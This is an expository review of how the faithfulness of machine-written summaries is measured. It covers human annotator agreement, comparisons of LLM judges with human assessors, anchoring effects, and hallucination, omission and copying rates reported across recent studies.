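Published papers often omit details that would help readers judge the labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers against 20 reporting criteria, such as the number of annotators, how the researchers recruited them and how closely they agreed. The papers came from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all used people to evaluate long machine-written texts. Only about half of the papers included the annotation guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to evaluate. Very few calculated in advance how large a sample they needed or reported statistical confidence.

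The reviewers gave credit for any information on a criterion, however vague, so these results favor the papers. The review also encountered the problem it describes. On yes/no questions about what a paper reports, the three assistant coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. That test covered only five papers, but the questions were meant to need little interpretation, and the coders had trained for three weeks.

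*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, 31 of which concerned summarisation. Of the 64, 20 reported high agreement between annotators, 15 medium and two low, while 27 gave no figure. The researchers suggest that some research teams chose not to report poor agreement. If so, the published figures make human judgment look more consistent than it is. More than 60% of the evaluations did not describe any quality control, and only six gave examples in their guidelines.

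Human evaluation is also becoming less common. By Mei and colleagues' count, 61% of papers on long-form generation included it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the papers. More papers appear to have used language models as judges over the same period.

### GPT-4o and the NIST assessors

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of people and a model on this kind of task. It compares GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with assessors from NIST, which organises TREC, an annual set of competitions for search and question-answering systems. The systems wrote answers with citations, and each judge decided whether the first passage cited for a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. The assessors labelled 22 topics from scratch and another 14 after seeing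 GPT-4o's labels, which they could change.

| Condition | Sentences | Same label | Kappa | "Full support": people / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6,742 | 56% | 0.33 | 41% / 46% |
| Editing GPT-4o's label | 4,165 | 72% | 0.57 | 44% / 49% |

Agreement on judgments made from scratch was modest even with only three labels to choose from, according to kappas calculated here from the published totals. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. The most notable disagreement was over sentences that GPT-4o called partially supported and the assessor called unsupported, which made up 15% of the total. These cases do not change the percentage of sentences entailed, because neither label counts as entailed. But GPT-4o also labelled sentences fully supported more often than the assessors did, which would raise a system's score by about five points.

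The two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the 45 submissions, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. Averaging over many sentences hides individual disagreements, as it does with human annotators.

To find out who was right when GPT-4o and the NIST assessor disagreed, the researchers had another person independently judge 537 of the disagreements. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31%. In the editing condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers take this as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative for assessing support.

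Some of the assessors' mistakes were careless. One answer sentence said that Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor chose "no support". In other cases, assessors chose "full support" for statements that were not in the passage, perhaps because they remembered the information. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence.

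The re-judging is still weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge. It relied on one independent judge, who labeled half of the sentences fully supported, while the assessors had labeled 47% of the same sentences unsupported. A lenient judge will side with the more lenient label whether or not it is right. The sample also contained only sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. If the independent judge would have accepted every label they agreed on, GPT-4o would match that judge on about 78% of all from-scratch sentences and the assessor on about 70%.

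Some of the verdicts are also debatable. One answer sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. The paper counts GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but GPT-4o was right under a strict rule about scope, because the passage the paper prints mentions only one such partner, John Mayer.

The researchers also gave the disagreements to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B. In the from-scratch condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The models may have agreed because they were right, but they may also have similar tendencies, since both chose "partial support" for about half of the sentences.

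### Anchoring

People who see a suggested answer before making up their own minds tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. An assessor who reads "full support" will look for a reason to accept it, and may stop once the passage seems to fit. In the TREC study, agreement with GPT-4o was 56% when assessors judged from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. Assessors would produce that increase if they accepted a little over a third of the labels without checking them and judged the rest as they would have from scratch.

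The topics differed between the two conditions, and easier topics in the editing condition are another possible explanation. A suggested label can also help an assessor, for example by prompting another look for a statement in the middle of a passage. The assessors who edited labels did not accept every suggestion. GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none in 6.3% of all cases with editing, compared with 5.9% without.

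The re-judging cannot show whether GPT-4o's labels anchored the assessors, because it covered only disagreements. When an assessor accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, the two agreed, so nobody checked the label. A better test would randomly assign the same sentences to both conditions and include some deliberately wrong labels. The share of wrong labels that people accept would measure anchoring directly. Anchoring is a real risk, since false suggestions from GPT-4 misled annotators in *STORYSUMM*.

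A milder form of anchoring can occur when models select which labels to review. Ding and colleagues rechecked the VeriGray labels that differed from at least one of the five models' judgments, so they did not review mistakes that all five models shared with the annotator. The final labels may therefore be somewhat closer to the models' judgments than independent labels would be. The simplest precaution is to have annotators record their own verdict before they see a model's, and to keep both versions.

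### Newer judges

For 17 topics in the 2025 competition, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the judgments of NIST's assessors with those of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released that year. The rankings were again similar overall, but the model gave every system a higher score than the assessors did. With half credit for partial support, the system ranked first by both scored 84% from the assessors and 95% from the model.

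The difference also varied greatly between systems. One system's score rose from 78% to 82%, while another's rose from 48% to 79%, which moved it from 17th place to sixth. A researcher therefore can't correct the model's scores by subtracting the same number of points from each. Although the rankings are similar overall, the model's ranking is not a reliable guide for choosing between two particular systems.

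Other language-model judges have also been too lenient. For *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, two people relabelled 741 decisions that Qwen2.5-72B had made about facts in meeting minutes. They agreed well with each other, but the model's kappa with them was only between 0.57 and 0.63 on faithfulness and conciseness. In 87% to 94% of the cases where the two people agreed with each other but not with the model, the model had accepted a fact that they rejected. The paper advises treating the model's scores as upper bounds.

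Language-model judges can also be too strict. On the hotel highlights, GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few. Telling the models to be more lenient, and giving them an example of a correct highlight, made them mark more errors. A judge's behaviour on one type of text therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

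Bedi and colleagues also compared their clinicians with GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, which labelled each summary in two passes. For the conversations, GPT-5's F1 on flagged sentences averaged 0.56, compared with 0.80 between the clinicians. GPT-5 found about half of the hallucinations the clinicians did. For hospital stays, its F1 was 0.48, slightly above the clinicians' 0.44. A model can hardly agree with two people much better than they agree with each other, so its score should be compared with theirs.

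Asking a model several times does not fix errors it makes consistently. The CARE system averages five GPT-5-mini ratings of each sentence. For the conversations, GPT-5 missed 19 hallucinations a clinician had flagged, and GPT-5-mini gave seven of them the highest support score. Models from the same family seem to miss some of the same errors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Models are more useful for screening. Bedi and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging a sentence until few summaries contained an unflagged hallucination, as judged by GPT-5's labels. With those settings, GPT-5-mini flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians considered hallucinated (73 of 83, counting each clinician's labels separately). Reviewers would have more to read, because it flagged between 8% and 24% of all summary sentences, depending on the dataset. Most of the documents in this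 test were also used to set the threshold, but without the clinicians' labels.

### What 83.6% accuracy means for a score

Ding and colleagues tested automatic judges on VeriGray's sentences. GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the annotators had saved had the highest balanced accuracy, 83.6%, compared with 82.5% without the pages. With the pages, it flagged 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 flagged only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, but 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful.

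The test favoured GPT-5 in two ways. It excluded the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, which are the hardest to classify, and GPT-5 was one of the five models that had helped find errors in the labels. But VeriGray's passages are harder than most.

Since balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful sentences equal weight, these figures imply that GPT-5 accepted 95.2% of the faithful sentences and wrongly flagged 4.8%. If those rates stayed the same for other systems, the judge's results would depend on how many errors there were to find:

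| Sentences that are unfaithful | Sentences the judge flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16.2% | 75% |
| 6% | 8.8% | 49% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 13% |

The first row is close to the mix in VeriGray, where the judge's missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the overall error rate it reports is about right. For a system that is wrong in 6% of sentences, the judge would report an error rate of 8.8%, and half of its flags would be false. For a system that is wrong in only 1%, it would report 5.5%, and most of its flags would be false. An improvement from 6% to 1% would therefore look smaller than it is.

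### Correcting a judge's rate with a human sample

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can work backwards from its flags:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors found − false-alarm rate)

In the second row of the table, this gives (8.8 − 4.8) ÷ (72 − 4.8), or 6%. The calculation requires the judge to be equally accurate on the new summaries and on the ones used to measure its accuracy, and the TREC results suggest that it often isn't.

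It is safer to have people label a random sample of the same summaries. The sample must include sentences that the judge passed as well as ones that it flagged:

corrected error rate = (share flagged × share of flags confirmed) + (share passed × share of passes that people reject)

The data from Bedi and colleagues allow a worked example. GPT-5 flagged 4.4% of the sentences in all the summaries of doctor-patient conversations. In the random sample of 15 documents, it had flagged 22 sentences and passed 443. Clinician 1 confirmed 16 of the flags and rejected 16 of the passes:

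(4.4% × 16/22) + (95.6% × 16/443) = 3.2% + 3.5% = 6.7%

The percentage entailed therefore falls from 95.6% to 93.3%. It would fall to 94.2% with clinician 2's labels, so the size of the correction depends on which clinician decides what counts as an error.

Checking only the few sentences that GPT-5 flagged would have made the estimate worse. Removing the false alarms would have lowered the estimated error rate from 4.4% to 3.2%, without adding the errors that GPT-5 missed. Those missed errors make up about half of the errors in the corrected estimate.

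GPT-5's labels save some human work, and a more accurate judge would save more. The 465 human labels alone give an error rate of 6.9%, with a 95% margin of about 2.3 points. Adding GPT-5's labels for the whole collection narrows the margin to about 1.9 points, roughly what 50% more human labels would achieve. Both margins rest on the assumption that the sentences are independent, which is optimistic with only 15 documents.

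Researchers can improve on a random sample by concentrating on doubtful sentences. On VeriGray, GPT-5 with web pages labelled over 60% of sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. People could label a small share of that group and a larger share of the rest, then weight each group by its actual size. They would still need some labels from the Explicitly-Supported group, because a 4% error rate there would account for a large part of a good system's mistakes.

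A comparison of several summarisers needs a separate sample for each one, since the judge may pass more unsupported sentences from some than from others. The annotators must also work without seeing the judge's labels. Otherwise they could anchor on those labels and agree with too many of the judge's flags and passes, which would shrink the correction toward zero.

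## What has the method found about recent language models?

In the human evaluations from 2025 and 2026 discussed here, annotators judged summary sentences against the whole source document rather than against source units, so the results are evidence only about sentence-by-sentence judging. Min and colleagues listed key facts from each source, and the clinicians who worked with Bedi and colleagues labelled source sentences, but both teams used these to find omissions. *From Single to Multi* (2024) comes closest to using source units as evidence. It automatically compares the points in a summary with a list of insights from the source documents, and the paper acknowledges that this could count a supported point as hallucinated if the list lacks it.

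### VeriGray's rates by model

In VeriGray, Ding and colleagues found the lowest share of unfaithful sentences (those labeled Fabricated or Contradicting) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at about 3%. GPT-5 had about 6%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, had the highest share, at 32%.

The gap between Claude's 3% and GPT-5's 6% is probably too small to mean much. The dataset seems to cover 13 models, ten from FaithBench and three newer ones. If the 2,044 sentences were spread evenly, each model would have about 157, with roughly five unfaithful ones for Claude and nine for GPT-5. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it could not plausibly account for the 50 or so unfaithful sentences from Qwen3-8B.

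About 16% of GPT-5's sentences also fell between the two categories, rated Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, a share that only DeepSeek-V3 matched. The source alone therefore supports at most 78% of GPT-5's sentences, while a study that counted all the borderline sentences as supported would report 94%. The prompt required every model to rely solely on the passage, so adding outside information was also a failure to follow instructions, even when the information was true.

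### How FaithBench's selection raises the rate

The rates in FaithBench are far higher. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, read 660 summaries of 66 short passages. Two or three annotators read each summary. The share of summaries with at least one "unwanted" hallucination ranged from 39% for GPT-4o to 74% for Command-R. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest share of fully consistent summaries, at 38%.

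These are shares of summaries rather than sentences, which makes them higher. But they are probably high mostly because Bao and colleagues selected passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. They reasoned that software can already catch obvious hallucinations, so people should spend their time on the hard cases. Detectors also agree about most clean summaries, so this selection discards many more clean summaries than obvious hallucinations, which makes it hard to infer a typical rate.

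A rate like GPT-4o's 39% on FaithBench is compatible with a much lower rate on ordinary documents. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 50 of them contain a hallucination, a rate of 5%. If the detectors disagree about half of the bad summaries and 4% of the good ones, the difficult set contains 25 bad summaries and 38 good ones, a rate of about 40%. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker in FaithBench because it selected whole passages instead of single summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rates and rankings may not hold for easier cases.

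The rankings also depend on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models on unwanted hallucinations, with a rate of 49%. Counting "questionable" and "benign" hallucinations as well raised its rate to 84% and moved it to a tie for seventh, because a benign hallucination was the worst fault in about a fifth of its summaries.

Claude's 49% is hard to reconcile with its 3% in VeriGray, which reuses FaithBench passages. A 3% error rate per sentence would affect about 14% of five-sentence summaries if the errors were independent. For VeriGray, Ding and colleagues discarded passages that contradicted themselves or were short relative to their summaries, and they relabelled everything under different definitions. Either change could explain much of the remaining gap, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

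### Results in English, Chinese and Japanese

Min and colleagues sampled 25 documents, without selecting for difficulty, from each of six kinds of text: news, government reports, medical papers, interviews, meetings and booking conversations. Three crowd workers judged each of 9,951 summary sentences with help from the model debate described earlier. For the six large language models, all from 2024, the average share of English sentences without a factual error ranged from 83.5% (Llama 3.1 70B) to 89.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). GPT-4o scored 86.1%. BART, an older summariser, scored 77.6% on the same documents, and mT5, another older system, scored 12.3%.

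Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes by the crowd workers. Two experts relabelled 624 of the sentences, and the workers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% against their labels. If the workers wrongly rejected 7.2% of faithful sentences and wrongly accepted 7.2% of unfaithful ones, a summariser with 96% of its sentences faithful would score about 89%. That would bring Claude's result close to its rate in VeriGray, but the equal error rates are a guess.

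All six models did worse in Chinese, by 6 to 8 percentage points. The Chinese documents were translations of the same texts, so the topics cannot explain the drop, but translation errors might. GPT-4o translated the documents, and bilingual reviewers corrected only the sentences that a second model had flagged as unnatural or inaccurate. Any remaining errors could have led both the summarisers and the annotators to make more mistakes.

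*Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026) collected 390 summaries of 130 BBC articles, with 1,938 sentences. GPT-4o and two smaller models with extensive Japanese training, Swallow (8 billion parameters) and LLM-jp (13 billion), wrote the summaries. The researchers restored each article's headline and opening paragraph to the source, which removes the flaw that inflated the hallucination rates reported for XSum in 2020.

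Six students, all native speakers, judged every sentence. A sentence failed if at least two of them rejected it and a majority of those chose the same kind of error. It passed only if all six accepted it. The remaining 188 sentences, most of them rejected by a single annotator, got no label. By the published counts, 238 of the 1,750 labelled sentences failed, or 13.6%. The rate would be 12% if all the unlabelled sentences had passed and 22% if they had all failed.

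This rate, too, comes from a selected sample. GPT-4o screened the summaries first, and the researchers kept an article only if at least one of its three summaries looked unfaithful. They then balanced the sample so that each model contributed a similar number of suspect summaries, which would hide much of any real difference between the models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o hallucinated less than the other two models, but their counts don't support this. GPT-4o's sentences received 64 hallucination labels, compared with 65 for LLM-jp and 85 for Swallow, but 56 of its summaries contained a hallucination, the same number as for Swallow and more than LLM-jp's 45.

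Tanaka and colleagues also report that whether one model hallucinated on an article barely predicts whether another did. They suggest that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the text. If so, comparing two systems on the same documents would narrow the margin of error very little. But the screening undermines this finding, because it removed the articles that all three models seemed to handle well, which would have been evidence that some texts are easy for every model.

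### Clinical summaries

The lowest hallucination rate comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

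The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The low figure pools 18 experiments of 25 notes each, most of which tested a different prompt or workflow, so it is not the rate of one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 under an earlier structured prompt, even though the extra step resembles listing source units and might be expected to help. More than a quarter of all the hallucinations came from that experiment. One of the better prompts produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and the paper reports slightly more hallucinations in their notes than in the model's, but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product had used the initial prompts, so an independent replication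 would be valuable.

Bedi and colleagues found more errors in summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. Across the three types of document, one clinician flagged 6.1% of the 772 sentences and the other flagged 4.7%. Both rates were slightly higher for summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the type closest to the consultations that Asgari and colleagues used.

Published clinical rates differ much more than this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of the spread comes from mixing shares of sentences with shares of summaries. The 1.47% is the share of sentences that were hallucinated in notes studied by Asgari and colleagues. Those notes averaged 29 sentences, and the published counts allow for up to 36% of them to have contained a hallucination. By comparison, in an evaluation of emergency-department summaries cited by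 Bedi and colleagues, 42% of the summaries contained at least one hallucinated statement.

### The results side by side

The table gives the share of sentences that failed, except in the last row, where the unit is the whole summary.

| Study | Models | Documents | Sentences | Annotators | Reason for failing | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | About 13, including GPT-5 | Short passages, chosen as difficult | 2,044 | Two graduate students | Fabricated or Contradicting | 15% overall; 3% to 32% by model |
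| Min and colleagues, English | Six large models from 2024 | 150 documents of six kinds | 9,951 in both languages, including older systems | Three crowd workers per sentence | Any factual error | 11% to 17% by model |
| Min and colleagues, Chinese | The same six | The same 150, translated | Included above | Three crowd workers per sentence | Any factual error | 17% to 23% by model |
| Tanaka and colleagues | GPT-4o, Swallow, LLM-jp | 130 Japanese news articles, screened for likely errors | 1,938 (1,750 labelled) | Six students | Two or more rejections, with a majority giving the same reason | 14% |
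| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, plus one set of notes by clinicians | 25 consultation transcripts per experiment | 12,999 | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | No support in the transcript | 1.5% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 46 medical documents | 772 | Two clinicians, reported separately | No support in the source | 6.1% and 4.7% |
| Bao and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-4o | 66 short passages, chosen as difficult | 660 summaries | Two or three per summary | An "unwanted" hallucination | 39% to 74% of summaries, by model |

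Comparing rows is not a reliable way to rank the models, because the studies differ in their choice of documents, their definition of an error, the skill of their annotators and whether they count sentences or summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, appears in three of the studies. Its failure rate is 3% of sentences in VeriGray; 11% in English and 17% in Chinese in Min and colleagues' study; and 49% of summaries in FaithBench.

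For the same reason, the table does not show that GPT-4 is safer than Llama 3.3 70B for medical notes. Changing the workflow multiplied GPT-4's hallucinations by six, which is a bigger difference than the one between the two studies. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because the models summarized the same documents and the same annotators judged the summaries, but balancing in the Japanese study removed some of the differences it might have measured.

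### Which kinds of error are common?

Invented content is among the most common errors in most of the studies. In VeriGray, Fabricated sentences outnumber Contradicting ones by about four to one. Asgari and colleagues classed 43% of the hallucinations in clinical notes as fabrications and 30% as negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that the transcript did not. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), people checked 100 Arabic summaries by each of 12 models, and the most frequent types of hallucination were fabrication and inconsistency with the source.

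The Japanese study seems to show the opposite pattern, with 151 intrinsic labels and 63 extrinsic ones. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because Tanaka and colleagues build on the categories of Maynez and colleagues, in which an error that misuses material from the source is intrinsic. The claim in VeriGray that a golfer tied a record with his two holes-in-one would be intrinsic by that rule, but Ding and colleagues label it Fabricated. Across the studies, bad sentences often contain plenty of material from the source.

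Small shifts in meaning may become more important as models reword more. Tanaka and colleagues added a label, Paraphrase Error, for sentences whose rewording changes the meaning without adding or contradicting anything. In one article, someone suggests that Pakistan may lose preferential treatment if it doesn't change its stance. The summary describes this as a warning that the treatment might be revoked. GPT-4o received 30 of these labels, compared with 11 for Swallow and 3 for LLM-jp. It also copied much less of the source's wording, with a word-pair overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.87 and 0.84 for the other two. GPT-4o is level with LLM-jp on sentence errors if these shifts are ignored, but level with Swallow if they are counted.

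None of these labels fits well when a sentence is wrong because it leaves something out. One article reports that Americans will fly into space from the United States for the first time in nine years. The summary omits "from the United States", which makes the claim false, since Americans had been launching from elsewhere. The six annotators chose four different labels for it. The summary clearly fails an entailment test, because the article could be true while the summary is false.

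Most of the Japanese summaries with hallucinations had them in only one sentence. This is consistent with the weak dependence between sentences in VeriGray, so a reader can't count on other errors in a summary as a warning.

### Where do errors occur?

Errors seem to become more common towards the end of a long summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found this in long-document summaries from four domains, and the effect was stronger in longer summaries. Human judgments of the clinical notes give this some support, as hallucinations were most common in the plan, which normally comes last. But the plan also differs in content from the rest of the note, because it records what the doctor intends to do, and a model may fill in the usual next step.

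The faithfulness of a summary sentence may also depend on which part of the source it draws on. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) divided long inputs into documents or sections and matched each summary sentence with the document or section that best supported it. On several datasets, sentences matched with the beginning or end of the input were more faithful than those matched with the middle. On others, only sentences matched with the beginning were more faithful. Asking the model to concentrate on a particular part improved faithfulness moderately, but summarising in stages reduced it.

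This result is much less secure than the sentence counts in the table because an automatic checker, MiniCheck, did the scoring. Its best balanced accuracy against human labels for long documents was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Wan and colleagues had MiniCheck score each document separately because they found that a GPT-4o judge's accuracy changed when they merely reordered the documents. A harder problem is that an invented sentence has no real position in the source, yet the method assigns it to whichever document gets the highest score. Human annotators could test the pattern better by linking each distorted sentence to the passage it distorts and treating pure inventions separately.

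### Models released in 2026

Human evaluation lags well behind model releases. The Japanese study and the study by Bedi and colleagues both appeared in 2026, but their human evaluators read summaries from models released in 2024. Bedi and colleagues also tested their system on summaries by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a language model supplied the labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest summariser covered here that has human judgments. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compares it with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials. One annotator rated 51 outputs on six scales. Unsupported claims had the worst average score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29, and the three models had broadly similar patterns of scores. The ratings apply to whole outputs, so they can't be converted into a percentage of supported sentences, and agreement between annotators can't be measured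 because there was only one.

No one appears to have published human sentence-by-sentence judgments of summaries by the strongest models of late 2026, so faithfulness percentages for these models probably come from automatic judges.

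## What can a high percentage not show?

Even perfect human labels would measure only how well the source supports what a summary says. A system could score close to 100% with summaries that omit the main point or leave readers with a false impression. Evaluators need to check for each of these problems separately.

### What a summary leaves out

A system that reduced every document to one safe sentence could score 100%. The bridge report entails "The city closed the Alder Street bridge on 3 March", but a driver would also want to know how long the repairs will take. Coverage measures this kind of omission:

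coverage = important source units conveyed ÷ important source units × 100

A summary could reach full coverage by repeating the whole source, so researchers pair coverage with a measure of padding:

conciseness = summary sentences that convey an important unit ÷ summary sentences × 100

*FineSurE* (2024), an automatic evaluation method, uses this pair of scores and calls coverage "completeness". It matches individual key facts with the summary, so it also shows which ones are missing.

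Suppose an editor decides that four facts in the bridge report matter: the date of the closure, the cracks, the expected length of the repairs and their expected cost. The table compares two summaries.

| Summary | Percentage entailed | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city closed the Alder Street bridge on 3 March. | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| The city closed the Alder Street bridge on 3 March. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs are expected to take six weeks and cost $2 million. About 12,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. | 100% | 100% | 75% |

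In UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues had people match key facts with summary sentences. Across nine summarisers, all from 2024 or earlier, about 91% of sentences were faithful, but the summaries conveyed only about half of the key facts. Claude 2.1 was the most faithful, at 97.4%, but conveyed only 50.4% of the key facts. GPT-4-turbo was 0.6 points less faithful, at 96.8%, and conveyed 66.3% of them.

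The contrast was greatest on long texts other than dialogues, where Claude 2.1 scored 99.3% for faithfulness and 32.0% for coverage. Some of the missing coverage is unavoidable, since a short summary of a long report has to omit things. Coverage therefore works best for comparing summaries of similar length.

Annotators agreed about as well on matching key facts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58) as on faithfulness (0.60). The choice of key facts is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some key facts matter more than others, but their formula counts them equally. In the example above, leaving out the closure would lower a summary's score no more than leaving out the price of the repairs.

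In medicine, omissions may be a bigger problem than hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues found 84 major hallucinations in their 450 clinical notes, but 286 major omissions. They report that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences, which looks low partly because the denominator includes clinically irrelevant sentences. One revised prompt reduced major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor, so it would have looked worse on faithfulness alone.

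Physicians evaluating other clinical tools also reported missing information more often than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers counted 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations. These counts are not error rates, because the physicians commented freely and did not check every sentence. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which physicians found hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25.

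Length limits can change faithfulness too. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a limit reduced the unfaithfulness of Llama-70B's summaries from 9.0% to 5.6% but increased that of Jais-70B's from 15.7% to 18.2%. It notes that a shorter summary has fewer places for an error. That alone would raise the share of summaries that are fully entailed, but not the percentage of sentences entailed, which is already divided by the number of sentences. That percentage would rise if the shorter summaries kept the facts the model was most likely to state correctly.

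### Copied summaries

A program that copied the first three sentences of every document would score close to 100%, so a high score is poor evidence that a system can reword a document accurately. Copying isn't necessarily a fault, since many readers would be happy with well-chosen extracts.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much faithfulness a system can gain from copying. They used two datasets with one-sentence summaries: Gigaword, which pairs the opening sentences of news articles with headlines, and WikiHow, which contains how-to guides. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the share of summary words that came from the source, then trained a separate copy of the model BART on each group. Three crowd workers judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. One table in the paper swaps the two WikiHow columns, as its other tables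 show, and the version below corrects this.

| Training examples | Gigaword: words copied | Gigaword: faithful | WikiHow: words copied | WikiHow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

Faithfulness rose by 17 points on Gigaword and 9 on WikiHow, although nothing in the training was designed to improve it. These four results form a control curve, which gives the expected faithfulness at each level of copying. A system's effective faithfulness is how far it scores above or below the curve.

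This changes the assessment of Loss Truncation, a training method that discards the examples a model predicts least well. On Gigaword it raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but also copying from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so copying alone could account for the gain. Ladhak and colleagues' method generates four candidate summaries and picks the least copied one that a classifier labels as faithful. It scored 84.2% for faithfulness with 64.6% of words copied, about 2.5 points above the curve.

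The trade-off can be avoided. When the researchers used the human labels to choose the best of the four outputs for each Gigaword article, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and only 63.6% of their words were copied.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. Lee and colleagues found no statistical relationship between faithfulness and rewording for the three proprietary models in UniSumEval. However, those models' average faithfulness scores were all between 96% and 98%, which leaves little variation to explain. In the Japanese study by Tanaka and colleagues, GPT-4o copied less than the other two models and made more paraphrase errors.

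*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) is a more direct test of the effect of copying. Its method makes a model more likely to choose a next word that follows the previous word somewhere in the source. Human judges compared summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with and without the method on 50 examples. They found the summary made with the method more faithful in 18% of cases and less faithful in 8%, with no difference in the rest. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant. But if each example received one verdict, the method won nine comparisons and lost four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

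Researchers can account for copying by reporting the share of copied words and the average length of copied passages alongside the faithfulness score. Ladhak and colleagues call the share of copied words "coverage", but it doesn't measure how many important facts a summary includes. It also helps to include a plain extract in the comparison, because a system that rewrites everything and is nearly as faithful as the extract has done something harder than copying.

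### Entailed sentences that mislead

Sentences copied from a source can still mislead when they are taken out of context. For example, a summary of the bridge report might read, "Inspectors found cracks in two of the Alder Street bridge's supports. About 12,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day." The report supports both sentences, so the score is 100%. But the summary leaves out the closure, so readers will conclude that thousands of people are driving over a damaged bridge.

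Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied such problems in 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had extracted from 100 news articles. Annotators looked for five problems:

- Incorrect reference (3.9% of summaries): a word such as "that" points to something different from what it meant in the article.
- Incomplete reference (15.4%): a pronoun has no clear referent.
- Incorrect link (1.1%): two passages appear connected in a way that the article does not support.
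- Incomplete link (10.7%): a sentence opens with a word such as "but", and the statement it contrasts with is missing.
- Other misleading content (4.9%): for example, the selection gives a biased impression.

An article about Mount Everest reports that more than 200 climbers have died trying to reach the summit, and that an Indian army team plans to remove rubbish from the mountain. A system that extracts parts of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". This falsely links the deaths to the cleanup, so an annotator who reads the passages together should reject it.

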